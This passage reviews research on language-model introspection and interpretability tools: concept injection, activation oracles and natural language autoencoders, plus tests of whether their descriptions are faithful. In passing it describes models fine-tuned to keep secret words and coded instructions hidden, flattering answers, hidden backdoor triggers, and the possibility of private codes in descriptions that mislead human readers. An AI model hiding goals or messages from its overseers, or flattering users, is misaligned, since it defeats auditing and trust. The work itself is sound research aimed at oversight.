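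Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

The failures varied with the strength of the injection. When the injection was weak, the model usually did not detect it. When it was very strong, the concept took over the answer. After an injection of "dust", for example, the model reported a faint speck of dust, as if it could see one. In one case the model denied detecting a thought about the ocean and then added that the ocean remained calm.

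Lindsey also tested whether the model says "yes" only because that lets it talk about bread. A revised prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of trials. Even successful trials support only the claim that the model detected the concept and named it. Opus 4.1 often added that the thought felt intrusive or artificial, but the experiment can't confirm those descriptions.

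### How a model detects an injection

The 20% figure may understate what models can do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies Google's Gemma 3 27B, a model whose internals anyone can examine. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, just as it teaches models to refuse harmful requests. When they removed a direction associated with refusal from the model's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The rate at which the model both detected and named the concept rose much less, from 4.6% to 24.1%.

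The researchers traced detection to two groups of features. One group, which they call gates, promotes the answer "no" and is active by default. The other is a very large number of "evidence carriers", each of which responds weakly to some kinds of disturbance. An injection activates some of the carriers, which suppress the gates, and the model can then answer "yes". When the researchers set the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model could still name the concept fairly often when the researchers wrote the start of its answer, so detecting a concept and naming it depend largely on different parts of the model.

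The mechanism appears during the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo, another open model, first became able to distinguish the two cases after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone didn't produce this ability.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found that models can detect an injected concept without naming it correctly. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections but correctly named only 13.9%. It named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three-quarters of those guesses were "apple". Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete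 and pleasant words, rather than words related to the injected concept, such as "toast" for "bread", as would be expected if the models had partly recognised it. Wrong names also tended to come earlier in an answer than right ones, as if the steering took time to make the right word likely enough to appear.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The model has a real signal that something is unusual, then makes up what it is. Their controls also give some reason for caution about the signal. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, it said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands. Its detection rate for real injections was higher, but part of the effect is a tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

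### Signals that the output denies

A model can also carry information about an injection while saying that it detects nothing. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only while it processed the first part of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the model had to rely on traces in its stored activations from that text. They then measured the probability that its next word would be "yes".

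With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, a difference too small to notice by reading only the answers. The researchers then added a document that explained how a transformer can access its earlier activations and summarised Lindsey's results. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. When they converted activations from intermediate layers directly into word probabilities, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% near layer 60 of 64 and then dropped sharply in the last few layers.

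The document doesn't simply teach models to introspect. It reduced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% that guessing would give. When the researchers asked Qwen only whether some concept seemed especially salient, meaningless filler text worked better than the informative document. The results still give reason not to treat a model's denial as evidence that its state can't be put into words, because Qwen could report the injection under one prompt and almost never did under another.

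Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found more sensitivity to content than Lederman and Mahowald did. When Qwen had to choose from a list of nine concepts, its intermediate layers identified "programming" almost every time and "death" in 89% of cases under the best prompt, but never "cats" or "bread". Choosing from a list is easier than naming a concept freely. Lederman and Mahowald also argue that injecting a concept may simply make that concept more probable, which would favour the right item even if the model hadn't recognised anything.

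### Confusion, anomaly detection or introspection?

The simplest sceptical explanation is that an injection confuses the model. This can raise its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words. Suppose a model would normally answer "no" with a probability of 99%. If an injection halves the gap between the scores for "no" and "yes", the odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and the probability of "yes" rises from 1% to 9%. The model would then say "yes" more often after injections only because it had become less certain.

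Victor Godet raised this concern in 2025. He found that injections into a Mistral model shifted its answer towards "yes" about as much when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about injected thoughts, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Lindsey, however, found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions in Opus 4.1. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, injections barely changed the answers to plain factual questions, and random noise of the same size as a concept vector had almost no effect on the answer to the question about injection.

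But injections did move Qwen's answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The probability of "yes" to these rose by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under several prompts it rose more than for the question about injection. Confusion therefore probably explains part of the effect, but it is less convincing as an explanation of all of it. Godet himself later found above-chance detection in a task without yes-or-no answers. In Gemma, researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between the two in both directions. For 23.3% of pairs, the model detected the injection in both directions, whereas a simple push towards "yes" should become a push towards "no" when reversed.

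*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts that the signal may be real but questions whether it is introspection. The paper sets two conditions. The first is privileged access, which means the report must use information that isn't available from the input. The second is that the report must come from a representation of the model's own state, not just from the state itself. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold could detect every injection without meeting the second condition.

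Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. In one, models saw sentences labelled according to the models' own activations and had to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier with access only to the input words did at least as well, so the models could have succeeded without self-knowledge. When the researchers instead based the labels on a direction in the activations that did not match the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

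Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text is the same with or without the vector. To test what models detect, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial. They didn't change the activations, but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified this as an injected thought. The models couldn't reliably distinguish injection from manipulation through the prompt even when each was a separate option.

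Singh and colleagues leave open whether models introspect in their strong sense, but conclude that current results don't establish it. Much of their argument is compatible with that of Lindsey, who defines introspection by what it does and suggests anomaly detection as a possible mechanism. The circuit in Gemma also looks like an anomaly detector, which makes it a real but crude mechanism for reporting an internal fact. The model can be right that something doesn't fit even when it is wrong about where the disturbance came from. A person who wants a true statement about a model's state can use such a report whether or not it counts as introspection.

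### Training models to report on themselves

If models are weak at detecting injected concepts by default, developers could train them to do it better. The researchers who studied Gemma trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations for every prompt. On 100 concepts that they hadn't used in training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. They also cite work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa, who trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts. That training made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

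A model can learn to report a state accurately without reading it, which researchers call causal bypass. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report the activity of one neuron at one word, which is much simpler than a thought. The models reported it as a number through an added output, not in a sentence. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers set the neuron to a different value, the reports for neurons in late layers usually did not reflect the change. The models had learned to infer the neuron's normal activity from other signals, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants inferred their reasons from common beliefs.

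Tang and colleagues then included changed values in the training itself. The new procedure minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{changed}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}}.$$

The first term penalises errors about the neuron's natural activity, the second penalises errors after the researchers set the neuron to a random value, and the third keeps the model's ordinary text predictions from drifting. The weights $w$ and $\beta$ set their balance. Training this way largely fixed the problem and also improved reports on unfamiliar text such as Bengali, where the usual clues were less reliable. The improvement didn't transfer to neurons or layers left out of training.

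Training also makes it possible to test whether a model explains itself better than another model can. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models, including a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, to describe directions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received a direction as if it were a word in its prompt and had to describe the kind of text that activated that direction. The scores below are out of 100. The first column shows how closely the descriptions of features matched reference descriptions, and the second shows how well the descriptions of whole activations predicted where similar activations occurred.

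| Model that wrote the descriptions | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the same model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (a larger relative) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B (an unrelated model) | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The model beat an unrelated model and a much larger one, but its predecessor did equally well. The advantage therefore comes from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. Earlier experiments on behaviour led to the same dispute. Felix Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models predicted their own answers better than other models trained on those answers did. Song and colleagues replied that models predict any similar model well and are most similar to themselves. Similarity is still useful in practice. With only 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while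 Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

### Reports of what drove a decision

A correct report of an injected thought about bread is only a content claim. One experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* comes closer to testing a role claim, and its result resembles choice blindness. The researchers made Opus 4.1 appear to have answered an unrelated request with "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally called the word an accident. But when they injected "bread" into its activations from before the answer, it often said the word was intentional and invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the answer had no similar effect. The model's response therefore depended on its earlier state, as an introspective account should, but its claim about the cause was false because the researchers had supplied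 the word.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, provide better evidence that models can make true role claims. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary agents. One agent, called Macbeth, chose between flats that differed in five respects, including ceiling height and floor area. Each agent had random weights $\omega_i$ and picked the option with the larger total

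$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the option's score on attribute $i$. The models saw only the choices, never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers measured the weights that the models' own choices implied and asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

The reported weights correlated with the measured ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before this training, the models' correlations were close to zero, so common sense can't explain the result. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75, compared with about 0.80 for the best published result for people. A report that ceiling height counts twice as much as floor area is a role claim in ordinary words, and it predicts how the choice will change if either feature of the flat changes.

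The models may have produced these reports without introspecting. Training on Macbeth's choices could have taught them to prefer high ceilings and, separately, to describe Macbeth as someone who does, with no connection between the two at the time of the choice. Training on correct reports also improved the models' accuracy about preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. But common sense could help there, because a model's beliefs about what a character would want could guide both the choice and the report.

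Li and colleagues tested role claims about single answers. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions and trained a copy of Qwen3 8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and to what. The copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama model. Before this training, Qwen rarely predicted any change, although about half of the hints changed its answer. The trained copy may succeed by working out how it would answer without the hint. Even so, it makes the comparison that Smith and Miller said participants could not make, and gives a true account of whether the hint mattered.

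The same paper extends the test to causes inside the model. The researchers replaced part of Qwen's activation for a prompt about Paris with the corresponding part from a prompt about Rome, and asked a trained copy whether the answer would change from France to Italy. It was exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% for Qwen without training. This is a role claim about an internal state, but a very limited one, because the researchers chose the activation and supplied it in the question. A user who asks "why?" needs the model to find the relevant cause itself.

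## Systems that translate activations into text

Li and colleagues trained models to describe single features and activations. Other researchers have tried to build general translators, which would let people read a model's state without first finding and labelling its features. One kind, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Another, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes an activation in text without being given a question.

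### Inserting an activation into a prompt

Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, need no extra training. Researchers record an activation while a model reads one text, then insert it in place of an ordinary word while the model reads a second prompt. If the second prompt asks what that word means, the model may describe what the activation represents. But the model was not trained to interpret such inputs. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that models not trained for this task did little better than chance at answering yes-or-no questions this way, though the prompt format may partly explain the result.

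LatentQA, also from 2024, added training, in which a second model learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the first model's activations. The activations come from conversations in which a system prompt (instructions a developer gives before the conversation starts) tells the first model to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate.

### Activation oracles

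Karvonen and colleagues combined the LatentQA examples with two other kinds. One consists of yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the other, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. The full training set had about a million examples.

The oracle usually starts as a copy of the target, the model under study. A typical prompt is "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks holds the place of one activation. If $v$ is the target's activation and $h$ is the oracle's own activation at that place, early in the network, the researchers replace $h$ with

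$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, so the oracle can accept activations from any layer, or even the difference between two activations.

The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrow set of examples. Some of these models give hints about a secret word but never say it. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations from conversations that didn't contain the word, then asked the oracle for it. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models followed coded instructions and kept them secret, and the oracle scored 59% on these, compared with 52%. It had been trained only on the original models, before anyone gave them secrets. The secret word affects every hint, so the oracle can sometimes state a reason for the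 model's hints that the model leaves unsaid.

Oracles can also detect traits. The researchers fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same harmless prompt. The oracle identified the subject of the fine-tuning about as well as the best earlier method. Oracles were much worse at recovering facts. Models fine-tuned on biographies of 100 invented people correctly answered more than 80% of direct open-ended questions about them. When the prompt contained only a person's name, oracles for the open models recovered about 14% of the facts, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered 35%.

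### What oracles get wrong

An oracle that has learned to predict nearby tokens can answer many questions by guessing the text and reasoning from it. Researchers call this text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles scored at or near chance on three tasks where text inversion can't help. In one, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model wrote it, and it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. In another, it had to detect that a model had changed its answer to suit the user, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned the user.

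The oracle can also add its own conclusions. In Anthropic's example, a model represents several details about a user but has not combined them. An oracle might infer from those details that the user is Irish and report that the model believes this. *Predictive Concept Decoders* describes a design that first compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, which limits the information the answering model can use.

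Some of the bad results came from the way researchers scored the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "no" to everything. On one test of detecting answers that flatter the user, the original oracle was right only half the time. But its scores for "yes" contained useful information that its one-word answers didn't show. A randomly chosen flattering answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83).

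Bauer and colleagues also changed the training. They had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but might be possible to answer from the activations for that part. They also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one. On AObench, their new benchmark, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They still call the gain in capability marginal, and recommend asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

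An auditor may not have a trustworthy model to build the oracle from. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues found that oracles do significantly worse without a safe base model. They tested a worst case and left open whether an oracle built from an early version of a model could audit a later one.

Reading the transcript often works at least as well as translating activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares several methods on tests for lies, flattery and cheating. A newer oracle averaged an AUC of 0.796, while a larger model that read only the transcripts averaged 0.828. The best method scored 0.907 by training the target model to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate observer role. Two larger models trained on the same questions and answers scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so access to the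 target's own computation probably helped. But the training checked the observer's answers only against visible behaviour, so the observer may have learned to predict that behaviour without reading the internal states behind it.

### The round trip

An oracle reports only what somebody thinks to ask about, and the question can suggest a plausible answer. Training an oracle also requires examples with known answers, and nobody has a list of activations with their correct meanings. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both problems by translating an activation into English and back again:

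1. The target reads a text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one position and one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network. They scale $h$ to length 1.
2. A full copy of the target, called the verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks for a description of $h$, with $h$ itself in the place of one token. It writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target that stops at the layer $h$ came from, reads $z$ but never sees $h$. A final transformation, also learned, turns its activation at the last token into an estimate, $\hat h$.
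4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to make $\hat h$ closer to $h$.

The last step minimises the average squared distance

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2\right].$$

In an NLA, the description takes the place of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features.

The two copies learn at the same time but in different ways. The reconstructor takes a text as input and has a known activation as its target, so it can learn by ordinary regression, with each step changing its weights slightly to reduce the error. The verbalizer chooses separate words, which can't be adjusted slightly to reduce the error, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the reconstruction error as its reward. For the open models, the researchers sample several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions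 more likely.

### Why the descriptions are in English

The loss does not reward readable English, so gibberish would score perfectly if the reconstructor could turn it back into the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable when they started from plain copies, because the verbalizer had never seen a middle-layer activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

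They fixed this with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what came next. For a text that stopped at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude noted that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed. The verbalizer then learned to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude saw only the texts, so its summaries were informed guesses about what the activations held. The verbalizer's later descriptions keep the summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings.

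A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to this way of writing. Apart from some rescaling, it learns to maximise

$$-\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, p_0),$$

where $p$ gives its current probabilities for the next token, $p_0$ gives the probabilities it had after the warm start, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ adds up $p \ln(p/p_0)$ over all possible tokens. If training raises the probability of a token from 0.4 to 0.5, that token contributes only $0.5 \ln 1.25 \approx 0.11$. If it raises a strange token from 0.001 to 0.5, the contribution is $0.5 \ln 500 \approx 3.1$. As Šekrst and Geld explain, this discourages descriptions that the reconstructor can exploit but people can't understand.

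The researchers arranged for the output to be English, so its readability is no evidence that the target's state had an English form to begin with. The reconstructions give some evidence that the words carry information through their ordinary meaning. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. That would be surprising if the verbalizer had been using a code hidden in its exact wording.

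### Fraction of variance explained

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares its error with that of a system that always guesses the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2\right]}.$$

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. Suppose activations had only two numbers. The first is 2 if the user pasted in a poem and −2 if they pasted in a contract. The second is 1 if the user wrote the document and −1 if somebody else did. The verbalizer's description includes the kind of document but not who wrote it, so the reconstructor has to guess 0 for the second number.

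| Document | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own poem | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| Someone else's poem | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| User's own contract | (−2, 1) | (−2, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| Someone else's contract | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) | 1 | 5 |

If the four cases are equally common, the average activation is (0, 0) and the FVE is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$. If the model reviews users' own work more kindly, this description omits the entire reason for a kind review, while a description that gave only the authorship would include it and score 0.2.

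An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and that 30% could contain all of the model's reason or none of it, so the FVE doesn't measure how much of the reason the NLA missed. For example, Munigety removed name features from GPT-2 that accounted for a large share of the variance, and the answers changed little.

### What NLAs recover

After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes much more training than the last.

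The descriptions also became more informative, as measured by five tests of whether they revealed information such as a user's occupation. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification test. The NLA for Opus had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests, although differences between the models make this hard to interpret. A language model that could read the whole input would probably do well on all five tests, so they are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs are needed.

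Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, later asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a piece of old prose, and the native language of someone writing in English. They then replaced the texts with descriptions of the model's activations from reading them. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all 32 wordings of the question. Its activations held information that is easy to put into words but that it usually failed to use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the advantage may disappear for stronger models.

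Better reconstruction did not always produce more useful descriptions. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions gradually gave less information about the period of a text and about the methods Qwen might have used on maths problems. The reward favours descriptions that help to rebuild the activation, and some facts an auditor wants may contribute little to that.

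They also built an NLA that reads 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, with a short final stage of training that rewards true claims about the text. It did better on most tests, but no better on the test closest to a role claim, which was telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise. In Denamganaï's terms, an activation may not settle such a claim.

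NLAs also work on models that differ slightly from the ones they were trained on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss of FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the same verbalizer to three models with different secret words. The text was identical each time, but the descriptions gave three different answers. Text inversion can't explain that difference, so the verbalizer must have used the activations.

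### A closely related method

Chalnev independently developed a similar round trip for Qwen3-8B, with a warm start, reinforcement learning and a penalty on unusual text. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between original and rebuilt activations. For vectors of length 1, the FVE would then be at most 0.6. The squared error between two such vectors is $2(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so a cosine of 0.8 means an error of 0.4, and the average squared distance from the mean can't be more than 1.

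Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but they left out simple facts. Given the activation just before a two-digit answer to a multiplication problem, the system never named the exact answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activations, identified the first digit every time. A digit is easy to put into words, so leaving it out reflects a weakness in the translator.

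### Cost

Activation oracles take fairly little computing to train. The one for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on a single H100, a processor used for AI, and the one for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 90 hours on the newer H200. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the reinforcement learning for an NLA raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start.

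Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript at just one layer would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical, so auditors have to choose which positions to read. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped reveal fabricated records, which affected many neighbouring activations, but it hid secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of the reply.

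### What reconstruction can't establish

A verbalizer can earn reward by quoting the text rather than explaining anything. To estimate how much, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. NLAs sometimes quote the text, though they can't fit all of a long text into 500 tokens. Šekrst and Geld point out that FVE compares vectors, not claims, so a description can contain false statements and still let the reconstructor produce nearly the right vector.

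Even an accurate description of one activation would be an incomplete account of a computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that NLAs can't currently reveal the geometry of a model's representations or the algorithm it is using. For the sum of 36 and 59, an NLA might describe an activation as representing a number near 92, but it couldn't show how separate routes combined to give 95.

They also raise the possibility that activations contain information the model can't express. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can find it in the activations. The verbalizer might have the same limitation because it begins as a copy of the model. That alone wouldn't make the trigger impossible to put into words, since someone who found it by another method could still write it down.

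## Tests of whether the translations are true

A translator can write a convincing description without using any information from the activation. It might repeat the target model's input text or rely on facts from its own training. So researchers need to check whether the translator uses the activation before they test whether its description is true.

### Does the translator need the activation?

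*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tested Patchscopes and a translator trained on LatentQA. In one set of tasks, the target model read about a subject such as the United States, and the translator had to name a related fact, such as its currency. The paper compared both methods with a copy of the same model that received the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this copy and the LatentQA translator both averaged 64% correct, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With a second model, Ministral 8B, the copy did better than both translators.

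Success on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a translator conveys privileged information, which can be obtained only from a model's internals. The researchers also trained another model to rebuild the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This worked about as well as the LatentQA translator on most of the tasks, so the translator could be succeeding just by recovering the input text.

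A fairer test uses facts that the target has been trained on and the translator hasn't. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. The target learned the facts, but both translation methods scored zero on every kind of question about them. In another version, the people had realistic names but shuffled attributes. The translators' answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

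The researchers then reversed the setup, training the translator but not the target on the invented facts. A faithful translator would have found none of these facts in the target. The LatentQA translator still gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses account for some of this, but the translator was probably also drawing on its own training.

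These results concern older methods and models with eight billion parameters. Activation oracles later recovered some facts about invented people, and the experiment with secret words showed that NLAs also use the activation. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%.

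Much of an NLA's description may still be a summary of the text. Denamganaï discusses a study by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could use descriptions from another model's verbalizer. The switch worsened reconstruction about as much as undoing 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning, so a good part of what the descriptions conveyed was not specific to one model. A reader would most want a stated reason to help predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, but Bazzani and Mossing cite another study in which several methods, including NLAs, were no better for this than the transcript alone.

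### Could the words be a code?

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop private meanings for words. For example, the verbalizer might call a text "informal" whenever the user is a doctor. The reconstructor would learn what this meant, but the word would mislead a person.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them, and shuffled the order of the passages. None of these changes harmed the reconstructions much, and the harm didn't grow during training. Rewriting the descriptions to remove contradictions, or cutting them to two or three sentences, did much more damage. But those changes also delete content, so they would make reconstruction worse even if the descriptions contained no code.

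Denamganaï ran a similar test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Another model rewrote descriptions of 60 conversations without changing their meaning. Denamganaï measured how far each rewrite moved the reconstruction, as a percentage of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. The median was 2.1%, much less than he had predicted. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%, which he interprets as a sign that any private convention is in the word order. But ordinary meaning also depends on word order ("the user corrected the model" doesn't mean "the model corrected the user"), so shuffling would move the reconstruction even without a private convention.

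These tests are good evidence that most of a description works through its ordinary meaning, but they can't show that every phrase does. About 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the distance to another conversation, and nothing in the text showed which ones would. The rewriting model was also a Qwen model, so it may have phrased some things the same way as the NLA. A single coded fact might have little effect on the reconstruction, even if it was the one an auditor most needed to know.

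### How many of the statements are false?

A plain-English description can contain confabulations, which are fluent but false statements about a model's input or processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulations about the input, because anyone can check those against the text. They used the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 to describe activations from ordinary documents, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into separate claims and judge them.

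One document was about Korean historical records. The NLA's output correctly identified the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty but included a false claim that the text referred to a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. In general, claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject.

Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, so the researchers look for repeated themes when they use NLAs. But repetition is only a rough guide, because neighbouring activations are similar and the verbalizer has the same biases at each one. If it tends to mention a certain source whenever a text is about the Joseon dynasty, it could wrongly mention that source at every token.

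Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results varied too much to use the reconstructor to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though it might be expected to fall if true claims are more useful.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and got a worse result. As the reconstructions improved, a larger share of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. In four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, this share was between 76% and 93%. One source text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about a real name, but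 gave it first as Kristopher Ellis and then as two other names.

The two studies used different models and judges, so it is unclear why one found a flat rate and the other a rising one. Neither found that training made the descriptions more truthful. The descriptions were still useful despite their errors. A judge model that saw only the descriptions from the released NLAs answered questions about the texts, such as their topic or sentiment, with 79% to 86% accuracy.

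One remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing did this in a short final stage of training, and it noticeably reduced the number of false claims. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A verbalizer can avoid false claims by saying almost nothing specific, such as "the model is processing text", which is always true.

A claim can also be true of the text but not of the activation, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks each claim against the activation itself. Even this stricter standard tests only content claims, not role claims, because it does not cover what the model later does with the information.

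### Distinguishing a true account from a close false one

Someone who oversees a model often has to choose between two similar accounts of it. Denamganaï tested whether an NLA could help, using the reconstructor in place of a human reader. The reconstructor turned each account into an activation, and the account whose activation was closer to the real one was chosen. This setup favours the NLA, because a human reader can't see the real activation and has not trained with the verbalizer.

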